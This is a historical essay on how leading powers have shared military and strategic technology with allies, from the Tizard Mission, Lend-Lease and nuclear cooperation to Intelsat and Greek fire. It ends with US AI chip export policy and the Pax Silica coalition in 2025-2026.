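Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. An aerial must be several times as wide as the wavelength to form a narrow beam, so a set that fits in an aircraft needs very short waves. By 1940 engineers could generate such waves only at low power. In a cavity magnetron, a magnetic field makes electrons circle past cavities in a block of copper, and the cavities resonate, much as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck. The British version produced about ten kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. The US Navy had an experimental radar at the same wavelength, but its transmitter was too weak and the Americans could make no further progress.

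Britain had already tried to trade secrets with the United States and failed. *The First Americans* (Sherman, 2016), a history of the first American codebreakers to visit wartime Britain, describes how the heads of the US Army and Navy repeatedly refused to release the Norden bombsight, an aiming device for high-altitude bombers. Britain also offered ASDIC, its submarine detection system, but then learned that the naval technologies it might get in return were either less advanced than its own or barred from export by American law.

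In July 1940 the British ambassador, Lord Lothian, told President Roosevelt that Britain did not want "a bargain of any description". Britain would send a small group to disclose whatever interested the Americans and hoped they would reciprocate. He added that Britain probably most wanted to use the American radio industry.

Dropping the bargain made sense, because Roosevelt could not have promised much. In June, Congress had banned sales of military equipment to other countries unless the heads of the Army and Navy certified it as surplus. The magnetron also gave the Americans a reason to build radar whether or not they felt they owed Britain anything. In *Cablegram 29*, Bruce (1940), Australia's High Commissioner in London, told the Australian minister in Washington that he wanted Lothian to appeal to American self-interest in the same way. Bruce thought that the United States could give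 no immediate help of great value short of declaring war, and that it was vital for the country to start organising its economy at once.

Tizard had suggested sharing radar in early 1940, but Winston Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt both disagreed, according to Bournemouth University's *The Tizzard Mission*. Oliver (1996), in *Top Secret Exchange*, a review of David Zimmerman's history of the mission, adds that many influential Britons believed German intelligence could easily obtain American secrets. They also doubted that American know-how would help Britain much. They were worried about leakage, in other words, and not about what the United States itself might do with radar. (American officials had a similar worry, that Germany would conquer Britain and capture whatever secrets they had shared.)

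France's defeat in June 1940 weakened the objections. Britain's military leaders came to support the mission, and on 30 June Churchill authorised it on condition that it reported beforehand which secrets it would disclose. In late July the War Cabinet ordered full and open disclosure.

American industry responded quickly. Bell Telephone Laboratories made the first 30 magnetrons in October 1940, and the Bell company had made more than a million by the end of the war. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology also opened its Radiation Laboratory in October 1940, which eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. The new radar sets came too late to help against most of the German bombing of Britain, but they later helped night fighters find bombers and helped patrol aircraft find surfaced submarines.

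The British had to explain the magnetron as well as deliver it. Edward Bowen, the physicist who carried it across the Atlantic, stayed in America to demonstrate it. When Bell's engineers X-rayed the sample, they found eight cavities where the drawings showed six. They had to consult its designer in England, who remembered that he had varied the number in two of the twelve prototypes, and Bell copied the sample.

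The Americans still refused to release the Norden bombsight. They also bargained explicitly over ships that September, trading fifty old destroyers for the right to build bases on British territory in the Western Hemisphere. But sharing a secret sometimes led the other side to share one too. In early 1941 four American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, where their hosts had orders not to discuss the German Enigma cipher. The Americans disclosed that they had broken Japan's main diplomatic cipher and gave the British a copy of the machine they used to read it. London then reversed its decision and told them about Enigma. Sherman thinks the Tizard Mission may have prompted this exchange, though he gives several possible origins for the American proposal that led to it.

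The case that the gift brought the United States into the coalition is weaker. Roosevelt had begun shipping surplus arms to Britain in June 1940, before Lothian made his offer, and the United States entered the war only after Japan attacked it in December 1941. Zimmerman argues that the mission created trust that removed "petty nationalistic security concerns". Oliver doubts that this claim holds up when examined closely, and American atomic policy after 1945 suggests he is right.

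Britain led in one technology, radar, but the United States was already the stronger economic power. Britain therefore gave up little influence over the United States by sharing radar, because it had little to lose. Kroenig's finding that suppliers are more willing to help states they cannot dominate fits this case, although his data begin later and cover only nuclear technology. Britain also risked losing everything if it kept the magnetron to itself and lost the war. A country that leads in most fields and is not under attack gives up more by sharing.

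### Lend-Lease and the Soviet Union

Six months after the Tizard Mission reached Washington, the United States became the main supplier. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the president provide "defense articles" and "defense information" to any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. Recipients could repay the aid in goods, property or other benefits. The *Report to the 78th Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* attributes these loose terms to the fact that the United States was giving the aid in its own defence and wanted to avoid unpaid war debts like those left by the First World War.

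Senator Robert Taft objected that lending war equipment was like lending chewing gum, since nobody wants it back. He was right about the equipment, very little of which was fit for peacetime use. But Roosevelt wanted the recipients to fight, and that didn't depend on getting the equipment back.

| Recipient | Aid, 1941–45 (billions of dollars) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and its empire | 31.4 | 63% |
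| Soviet Union | 11.3 | 23% |
| France | 3.2 | 6% |
| China | 1.6 | 3% |
| Others | 2.6 | 5% |

Lend-Lease aid totaled about $50 billion, or 17% of what the United States spent on the war. Recipients supplied $7.8 billion in return, mostly in services such as the use of bases, and $6.8 billion of that came from Britain and the Commonwealth. Churchill (1949), in *Their Finest Hour*, estimated that American aid raised Britain's munitions effort by more than a fifth. He wrote that it let Britain fight as though it had 58 million people instead of 48 million.

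The Soviet Union was a much less likely partner. Churchill describes it in 1940 as "a hostile neutral actively aiding Hitler". Germany invaded it in June 1941, and Roosevelt extended Lend-Lease to it that October. He believed the Allies would be far more likely to lose if the Soviet Union fell. Most of the German army was already in the east, so the aid could help keep it there but could hardly have drawn it there, which the Blotto account of Lend-Lease would require.

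Historians disagree about how much Lend-Lease aid helped the Soviet Union. The Russian historian Boris Sokolov argues that without it the Soviet Union could not have won, or even kept resisting, because it did not have enough fuel, ammunition and equipment of its own. David Glantz, an American historian of the eastern front, thinks the Soviet Union would probably still have won but might have needed another 12 to 18 months. He credits the Soviets with stopping the Germans in 1941 and 1942. He thinks the aid mattered most afterwards, because without American trucks and trains, Soviet offensives would have outrun their supplies within days.

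The delivery dates support Glantz's view. Only 2% of the total tonnage arrived in 1941 and another 14% in 1942, so about five-sixths came after the worst of the German advance. But tonnage can understate the value of early deliveries. Western tanks, mainly British, made up 30% to 40% of the medium and heavy tanks defending Moscow in December 1941, when Soviet factories were still recovering from their evacuation eastward.

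The different goods also had very different effects:

- **Trucks.** The United States sent more than 400,000 trucks and jeeps, and by 1945 nearly a third of the Red Army's trucks were American. They carried supplies behind the advancing troops, and Soviet factories could concentrate on weapons.
- **Railway equipment.** Lend-Lease provided about 93% of the railway equipment that the Soviet Union acquired during the war. This sounds decisive, but the 1,900 or so steam locomotives joined a stock of at least 20,000.
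- **Food.** Germany's advance cost the Soviet Union about two-fifths of its sown land. Even so, David Suadicani, who worked from Soviet archives, puts Lend-Lease food at less than 1% of the total available and finds that most of it arrived after the Battle of Kursk in 1943. Processed food for the army mattered more than that share suggests.
- **Machine tools and factories.** These helped the Soviet Union to produce for itself. The United States even shipped it a complete tyre plant from Ford's works at River Rouge. Unlike food or fuel, such equipment could stay useful long after the war.

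If Glantz is right, the United States got a good return. It spent about 4% of its war budget on Soviet aid and may have shortened the war in Europe by a year or more, while Soviet soldiers did most of the fighting against the German army.

The partnership ended soon after the fighting did. The United States formally stopped Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union on 12 May 1945, days after Germany surrendered, though it continued some deliveries for the war against Japan. By 1948 the two countries were in open confrontation over Berlin. They also disagreed about the aid, which the Soviets regarded as a gift to their war effort. The Soviets returned some ships as stripped hulls. In 1972 the Soviets agreed to pay $722 million, and the United States wrote off the rest.

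Most of the equipment could do little harm to the United States by then, because it was worn out, destroyed or losing its supply of spare parts. Soviet territorial gains may have been a more lasting problem. If American trucks kept Soviet offensives moving, they also helped the Red Army reach central Europe, where it later faced the West. Roosevelt would have had trouble avoiding this, since he could not speed up Germany's defeat in the east without strengthening the Red Army.

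Britain received almost three times as much aid as the Soviet Union, and the United States cut that aid off abruptly as well. Britain had to buy the supplies still arriving, at a large discount, with loans that it finished repaying in 2006, but it remained an ally. Since both countries received generous aid and then lost it, the aid cannot explain why only one of them remained an ally. Their political systems and their aims in Europe probably mattered far more.

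### The atomic bomb: shared, withheld and shared again

Britain began the atomic partnership as the leader and ended it as the recipient. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Enrico Fermi was sceptical when Tizard's group described the idea to him in New York. Britain started the first project to design such a bomb in 1941 and pressed the Americans to take the idea seriously. Once they did, they built on a scale that Britain could not match in wartime. The Manhattan Project came to employ more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, over nine-tenths of it for factories and the production of fissile material.

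Churchill and Roosevelt merged the two projects in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties. The agreement also gave the United States a veto over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. British scientists joined the American laboratories, and a joint trust bought uranium for both countries.

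In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a further note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home, which extended atomic cooperation past the end of the war. Roosevelt died seven months later. The note then gave Britain very little protection, because it did not bind his successor and few people besides Roosevelt had known about it. When a British representative raised it in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy.

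Congress then ended technical cooperation by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. It prohibited anyone from giving atomic secrets to other countries, including allies, with penalties up to death. While Congress was debating the bill, the police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, and the case hardened opinion against sharing.

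The fear of leaks had a real basis. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team, had passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. But his spying came to light only in 1950, after the first Soviet test. Cutting Britain off in 1946 could not undo earlier leaks, and excluding the British from the start would still have left the Soviets with American sources in the project.

The cut-off did not stop Britain from getting the bomb either. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own, partly because the Americans had stopped cooperating and partly because they feared the United States might return to isolationism. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, led the design, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Britain's scientists had gone home with much of what they had learned, so the cut-off left Britain to repeat the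 expensive parts of the work.

Because of the withdrawal, the United States also lost some of its influence over Britain and its access to raw material. Under the wartime purchasing arrangement, Britain held a large stock of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which the American programme needed. To get it, the United States agreed in January 1948 to share limited technical information, and Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb.

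In 1949 the United States tried to regain some control by offering to make American bombs available if Britain curtailed its own programme. Britain would have had weapons well before 1952, but most of the bombs would have stayed in North America. The British refused to depend on another country for such an important weapon. They proposed a more limited version of the deal, but American officials and senators opposed it, and Fuchs's arrest ended the discussion.

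The two countries kept sharing other military secrets throughout this period. The State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*, from 1950, include a policy of "full and frank interchange" except in a limited number of declared fields. Either government could add a field to the exceptions by notifying the other. The United States could thus keep the alliance while withholding its most valuable technology, at least when its partner feared the Soviet Union as much as it did.

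### Why the Americans resumed

An ally seeking technology has to deal with both the president and the legislature of the leading country, and the two may disagree about sharing. President Eisenhower wanted to restore atomic cooperation as soon as he took office in 1953, and called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation". Congress relaxed the act in 1954, and an agreement the following year allowed some exchange of information. But when Eisenhower offered Britain submarine reactor technology in 1956, the congressional committee on atomic energy objected, and he withdrew the offer with an election approaching.

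Two events in the autumn of 1957 changed the politics of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which shocked Americans who had assumed they were ahead. On 8 November Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear device, the much more powerful type of bomb that the United States had first tested in 1952. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958.

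Sputnik and the 1957 British test came only five weeks apart, so their effects are hard to separate. Earlier events suggest that neither would have been enough alone. Britain had hoped its 1952 atomic test would restore the partnership, but it did not. The Soviet test of a bomb boosted with thermonuclear fuel in August 1953 led only to the modest reform of 1954. Sputnik gave Congress a reason to want stronger allies, while the 1957 test meant the United States had less to give away and something to learn in return.

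The agreement allowed the two countries to exchange weapon information and nuclear materials. It also let Britain buy a complete submarine reactor with ten years' fuel. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium to the United States and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a small amount of tritium. Britain later bought American missiles to carry its own warheads. The two governments renewed the agreement repeatedly and in 2024 extended it indefinitely.

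Britain thus accepted a dependence on American supplies that it had rejected in 1949. One likely reason is that it now had its own programme to fall back on, so it had less to fear from an American threat to cut them off. If so, a leading country that wants an ally to rely on it may do better to let the ally keep some independent capacity than to insist that the ally give it up.

### A war under way and a threat still to come

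Germany's attacks made Lend-Lease safer for the United States than a peacetime gift would have been. The Soviet Union could hardly resume its earlier cooperation with Germany while German armies were trying to destroy it. American officials could see within months whether the Soviets were using the equipment to fight. They also had little reason to worry that the aid would provoke an attack on the Soviet Union, because Germany had already attacked.

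A leader preparing for a threat that may arrive in ten years has none of these advantages. Its ally can still make terms with the rival, and the rival can still strike before the technology is ready. Even when Britain shared military technology with the United States through the Tizard Mission, the United States was still at peace but Britain was already fighting for survival.

American atomic policy after 1945 is the closest case to the peacetime problem. The United States was far ahead, Britain was a willing ally, and both expected the danger to come from the Soviet Union. Yet the United States withheld its main atomic secrets for 12 years and shared them only when the Soviet Union seemed to be overtaking it. The war that the two countries prepared for never came, so nobody knows whether Britain would have used its weapons as the United States hoped.

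## Cold War cases: China, Atoms for Peace and Intelsat

In October 1957, while American law still kept most atomic secrets from Britain, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a bomb. Less than 12 years later, Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. Meanwhile, the United States shared civilian reactors, and communications satellites from 1964, with countries it hoped to keep out of the Soviet camp. Neither superpower was at war with the other, so these cases are closer than Lend-Lease to the problem of arming a coalition against a future threat.

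### What the Soviet Union gave China

The Soviet Union and China became allies in 1950. Over the next decade, the Soviets helped China build about 150 large industrial projects, including steelworks, power stations and a truck factory at Changchun. They sent designs, machinery and engineers, who taught Chinese workers to run the plants. China paid for most of this through trade and loans, but it could not have bought the same things from Western countries, which had an embargo on China.

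Stalin would not share nuclear know-how. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, describes how in 1950 he showed Mao Zedong a film of the first Soviet atomic test and indicated that Soviet weapons could protect China. The film made Mao more determined to have nuclear weapons of his own.

Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing in October 1954, when he was still competing for power in Moscow. Mao asked for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev told him to spend the money on the economy instead, but offered a small research reactor. Three months later, China's leaders approved a secret weapons programme, so they intended from the start to use the civilian help for a bomb.

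Soviet help with weapons followed another struggle in Moscow. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated a group of rivals in the party leadership, and in early July he sent a colleague to ask for Mao's support, which Mao gave. Within weeks the Soviets offered to help with nuclear weapons and missiles, and the two governments signed an agreement on 15 October. The Soviet Union promised a model atomic bomb for teaching, with blueprints, as well as sample missiles and equipment for enriching uranium.

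Shen and Xia infer, largely from the timing, that Khrushchev was repaying Mao for his support. If they are right, this explains why the Soviet Union is an exception to Kroenig's finding that powerful states avoid giving sensitive nuclear help to countries they could otherwise coerce. The transfer strengthened Khrushchev's own position, even though it weakened the Soviet Union's. China also publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

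The Soviets kept their best technology to themselves. Their specialists could lecture only on the parts of a 1951 bomb design that they had worked on, and Moscow rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2 missiles that China received. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's programme, concluded that the Soviets wanted to stay well ahead and have China copy outdated equipment. The old missiles were still useful for teaching. By July 1958, Soviet instructors and their first Chinese students had trained 1,357 soldiers to use them.

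### How the partnership broke down

In the summer of 1958, without consulting Moscow, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government of Taiwan. The United States backed Taiwan, so the attack could have drawn the Soviet Union into a nuclear war. Khrushchev publicly promised to protect China, but he began to regret the agreement to help China build the bomb.

A smaller dispute during the same crisis was over whether China would share technology in return. A Taiwanese aircraft fired an American Sidewinder, a new heat-seeking missile, which landed in China without exploding. When the Soviets asked to examine it, the Chinese first ignored the request and then said they were still studying it. They handed it over months later with the heat sensor missing. China may have lost the sensor rather than hidden it, but Khrushchev was angry enough to withdraw an offer of help with a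 longer-range missile. A grant-back clause like those in patent licences would have been just as hard to enforce.

The Soviets then delayed sending the model bomb. They asked China to build a special storeroom for it, and complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. According to a Russian account, the model was already in guarded railway cars. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery because news of it could wreck talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. It proposed to reconsider in two years.

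At first Khrushchev meant this as a warning rather than a complete break. The Soviets had agreed that February to sell China designs for warships and missiles, and they kept sending military specialists. But relations worsened after the leaders quarrelled in October 1959, and by 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist had left the Chinese nuclear industry, taking important blueprints with them.

### What China did alone

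China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, just over four years after the Soviet specialists left. By then China had finished much of the work the Soviets had abandoned. Of the 30 nuclear industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build, only nine were complete by September 1960. Another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start projects over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

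China also had expertise from outside the Soviet Union. Qian Sanqiang, who led its nuclear physics institute, had studied in Paris for over a decade, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Qian Xuesen, the head of its missile academy, had trained in the United States. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, seven years after Soviet nuclear help ended.

People disagree about how much time the Soviet help saved. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this figure and argues that the help hindered China in the longer term, citing research on technology that the Soviets failed to deliver or described only vaguely. But incomplete help can still be better than none. Shen and Xia think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and their evidence is stronger. The Soviets helped China find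 uranium and design its nuclear plants, and about 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering. Without Soviet help, China would probably still have built a bomb, but later.

### Whether the aid or its withdrawal made the rival

The withdrawal angered Chinese leaders, who named their bomb project "596" after June 1959, the month the Soviet Union broke its promise. But the quarrel had started earlier. China had shelled Jinmen and withheld the Sidewinder while it was still receiving Soviet help, and Mao already wanted an independent bomb.

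The decision's main effect was that Moscow lost its influence. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, called it a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left the Soviet Union without leverage. Delivering the technology in stages had not protected the Soviet Union, because the early stages included so much training and industrial equipment that China could work out the remaining steps itself.

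The border fighting lasted from March to September 1969. Mao worried about a Soviet nuclear strike, and that year's Communist Party congress urged the country to prepare for major nuclear wars with both superpowers, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). The Soviet Union still had a far larger arsenal but now had to consider that China might retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell whether this restrained the Soviets.

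The aid therefore did more than the withdrawal to make China a dangerous rival, although neither explains why China became hostile. If the Soviet Union had never helped, the two countries might have quarrelled anyway, but China would probably have been weaker in 1969. If the Soviet Union had continued its aid, it might have kept some influence, but it would also have strengthened a partner that was already taking risks without consulting Moscow.

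### Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The United States then began to supply other countries with research reactors, fuel and training.

The American government planned Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech as part of a publicity campaign. It aimed partly to win over other countries by getting the world to associate American nuclear technology with peaceful uses. During his presidency, the country's own nuclear arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to about 20,000.

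The Soviet Union made its own offer of civilian reactors to China and several eastern European countries in January 1955. Two weeks later, in a speech that Shen and Xia reproduce, Premier Zhou Enlai told Chinese officials to publish articles praising the Soviet help. He pointed out that the Soviet Union was generating electricity from atomic energy while the United States was using it for weapons. This is the competitive shaming that Colgan and Miller describe, although Khrushchev also had his own reasons for helping China.

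The programme spread nuclear technology widely. The United States exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, mostly as fuel for research reactors, and the Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons under a similar programme. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the American exports were enough for roughly a thousand bombs. No country is known to have made a weapon from the exported uranium, but governments later spent decades trying to recover it because terrorists could steal it.

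The buyers promised to use what they received for peaceful purposes, and most agreements let inspectors check. Under these safeguards, inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the results with the buyer's records. The checks can reveal missing material, but they cannot stop a trained engineer from moving to a weapons programme.

Without inspections, India was able to use civilian nuclear aid to build a nuclear explosive. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. The agreements predated the IAEA, which began work in 1957, and relied on India's promise of peaceful use. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in the device it exploded on 18 May 1974. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept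 the reactor running until 2010.

India also bought two American power reactors for Tarapur and accepted inspections there. It is not known to have used their plutonium for weapons, even after the United States stopped supplying fuel. The contrast suggests that inspections work better than promises, but doesn't prove it, because India already had another source of plutonium.

The United States didn't gain a firm ally in India, which stayed outside both blocs and signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. Iran was an ally when the United States supplied it with a research reactor in 1967. The 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power, which inherited the reactor and many of the trained staff, an outcome that screening the Shah's intentions could not have prevented.

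The best defence of Atoms for Peace is that it gave suppliers something to trade for inspections. Few governments would have let foreign inspectors into their laboratories without getting something in return. The programme helped to create the IAEA, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later extended a similar exchange to most states. Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union could also supply reactors, so if the United States had refused, the technology might have spread almost as fast and with fewer conditions.

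This defence is persuasive for the later exports, but less so for the early ones. The United States and its partners provided training and equipment before the inspection system was ready, and they could not attach new conditions to knowledge that recipients already had. Statistical studies differ on whether civilian help made weapons programmes more likely overall. The programme seems to have done less to build a coalition than to establish rules.

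### Intelsat

With satellites, the United States kept much more control. It led in communications satellites in the early 1960s, but it could not build an international network alone, because a call from New York to Paris needs a ground station in France. In August 1964 it joined other countries in founding Intelsat, a jointly owned body that would run a single global system. American officials hoped to establish it before the Soviet Union could offer an alternative.

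Intelsat's founding terms appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a fixed share of the costs and held that same share of the satellites and the votes.

| Member | Initial share |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Canada | 3.75% |
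| Australia | 2.75% |
| Thirteen others, including Japan and Italy | 11.9% |

New members would reduce everyone's share in proportion, but newcomers together could take no more than 17%. The American share could therefore fall only to about 50.6%, still a majority. On major decisions, such as the type of satellite, budgets and launches, the United States also needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes. France and West Germany together had only 12.2%, so their support alone was not enough. The other members could never approve a major decision without the United States.

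The United States also ran the system through the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private American company that Congress had authorised in 1962. Comsat recommended designs and chose contractors, although the members' committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. Intelsat bought its satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes Aircraft, according to COMARA (2025), an association of former Comsat employees.

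Members did receive some know-how. They could use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment. The agreement excluded information about rockets and launching, so a member could learn to build parts for the shared system without learning how to launch a competing one.

At the time, the United States was the only Intelsat member that could put a communications satellite into the high orbit the system used. In 1965 President Johnson's government decided to withhold help from foreign satellite systems that might compete with Intelsat. When France and West Germany built their own Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed to launch them only if the two countries did not use them commercially. The first was launched in 1974. The dispute strengthened the French case for an independent European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in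 1979 and later competed with American launchers.

American control declined partly because the founders' 1964 terms were temporary and required a conference on permanent ones within a few years. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told the COMSAT History Project that the new agreement took 27 months to negotiate, although an earlier head of the delegation had expected to finish in a single meeting. It came into force on 12 February 1973, when Intelsat had grown to more than 80 members, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*.

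The new agreement based each member's share on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. An international staff replaced Comsat as manager over the following years. Members could set up separate international systems, but first had to consult Intelsat to avoid causing it significant economic harm. By the 1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter.

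The United States had a good reason to honour its promise to renegotiate, because members could leave on three months' notice and each departure would have made the network less useful to American callers. A leader that can use its technology without its partners does not have this reason, which limits Intelsat's usefulness as the model for AI that some writers have proposed.

Intelsat attracted members and delayed competitors, but it is weak evidence that sharing technology wins military loyalty. Its members gained telephone and television links and were not asked to fight for the United States in return. Intelsat also did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from founding their own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

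### Byzantium's refusal to share Greek fire

The Byzantine Empire did not share Greek fire, a burning liquid that its ships sprayed at enemy vessels, even with allies. It first used the weapon in the 670s against Arab fleets attacking Constantinople. In the tenth century, Emperor Constantine VII instructed his son never to give it to foreigners, and to tell them that an angel had revealed it and forbidden the empire to share it.

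The secrecy worked for centuries. Byzantine fleets used Greek fire against Russian attackers in 941 and again about a century later, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Greek Fire*. The Bulgarians captured some of the liquid and 36 devices for spraying it in the early ninth century, but they could not use them because few people knew how to operate the weapon and the empire did not teach outsiders.

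Secrecy meant that nobody outside this small group could preserve the recipe. Sky History's *Greek fire* blames secrecy for the loss of the recipe around 1200. The empire may also have lost access to the right ingredients. When the historian John Haldon led an attempt to recreate the weapon in 2002, his team chose a special kind of crude oil that has few sources, according to Southern Cross University.

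In 1204 a crusading army captured Constantinople with the help of a Venetian fleet, and the chroniclers do not mention Greek fire among the city's defences. An ally that knew the recipe might have kept the weapon available. But Venice had been one of Byzantium's most important naval allies, and if the Byzantines had shared the recipe with it, Greek fire might have been used against them.

### Control and independence

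| Case | Kind of transfer | Could the leader withdraw it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet aid to China | Factories, training and weapons know-how | Only what it had not yet delivered | A few years of political support, then a nuclear-armed rival |
| Atoms for Peace | Research reactors, fuel and training | Fuel and parts, but not training | Inspections and a basis for the later treaty; some recipients became more capable without becoming allies |
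| Intelsat | Access, part-ownership and limited know-how | In part, through control of launches | A large membership and a gradual, negotiated loss of American control |
| Greek fire | None | Nothing to withdraw | Centuries of advantage, then a lost technology |

The United States had the most control over Intelsat, but communications satellites did little to help its partners resist an attack. The Soviet Union gave China technology that could change the balance of power and that it could not take back. The stakes may therefore explain the difference in outcome as much as the design of the agreements does.

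Withholding the most important part of a technology also gave capable partners a reason to develop it themselves. Britain did this after the McMahon Act, China after the Soviet Union withheld the model bomb, and Europe after the dispute over Symphonie. Each succeeded within about ten years, so withholding the technology gained the leader time but did not give it lasting control.

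## How AI technology has been shared with allies since 2025

In January 2025 the American government planned to ration advanced AI chips among its partners. By the end of 2026 its diplomats were marketing American AI abroad, and the government had agreed to let Qatar buy up to 300,000 advanced chips. It was also forming a coalition called Pax Silica to secure the supplies that AI depends on. China was building its own coalition and releasing models that anyone could download.

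Federal agencies under the Trump administration now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The change follows Executive Order 14434, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the agencies' documents, the term covers ordinary chips and software, not superintelligence in the usual sense.

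### Rationing chips by tier

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. The framework divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other states under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most countries fell into the middle tier, which required licences and capped how many chips each country could buy.

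India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were in the middle tier. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, reports that they objected to having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The limit reduced the damage that a defector or a smuggler could do, but it also implied that friendly states would never be full partners.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. BIS never enforced the framework, so nobody knows whether rationing would have pushed middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers.

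### Selling the whole stack

President Trump's Executive Order 14320, of July 2025, set a different aim. It directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems, both to extend American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on AI from adversaries. The department opened the resulting American AI Exports Program to applications on 1 April 2026. The terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each group of companies, or consortium, had to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

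1. chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
2. data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as medicine, farming or defence.

An American company has to lead each consortium. The department presumes that the hardware has enough American content if US manufacturing accounts for at least 51% of its value, though packages can still qualify below that level or fail above it. Americans must also own at least 51% of any company that owns a model in the package. A foreign open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may qualify if an American-owned company deploys and supports it. Models from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, are not eligible.

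Partner countries wanted their own companies to take part. A White House official promised in February 2026 to integrate partners' "national champions", but the Atlantic Council noted that foreign firms appeared to be ineligible under guidance from March. The April call lets a foreign company supply the main hardware or the model in exceptional cases, but only in a package for its own country. A French company could help to sell American AI to France, for example, but could not use the programme to lead a package for Kenya.

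Companies had submitted 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department approved the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, lead the consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

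American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The other benefits are faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Some of that financing could come from ExportAI, which the Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. From 30 November companies could also apply for support with a single deal, without offering all five layers.

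None of this guarantees a sale, a loan or a licence. The 33 approvals show what American companies want to sell, but not what other governments will buy or how they will behave afterwards.

The packages mostly transfer finished goods and access. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's cloud service and uses both its own models and those of other companies. A government that buys it learns to use AI agents but little about how to train a model or make a chip. Such transfers are near the bottom of the Defense Science Board's 1976 ranking for the capability they transfer. This suits a coalition leader worried about defection, but it does less to create a partner that could continue without the leader's help.

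### What the members of Pax Silica bring

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its stated aims include reducing "coercive dependencies" and protecting sensitive technology, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). Eight partners attended the first summit, and six of them signed the founding declaration alongside the United States: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and the UAE did not sign, KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported.

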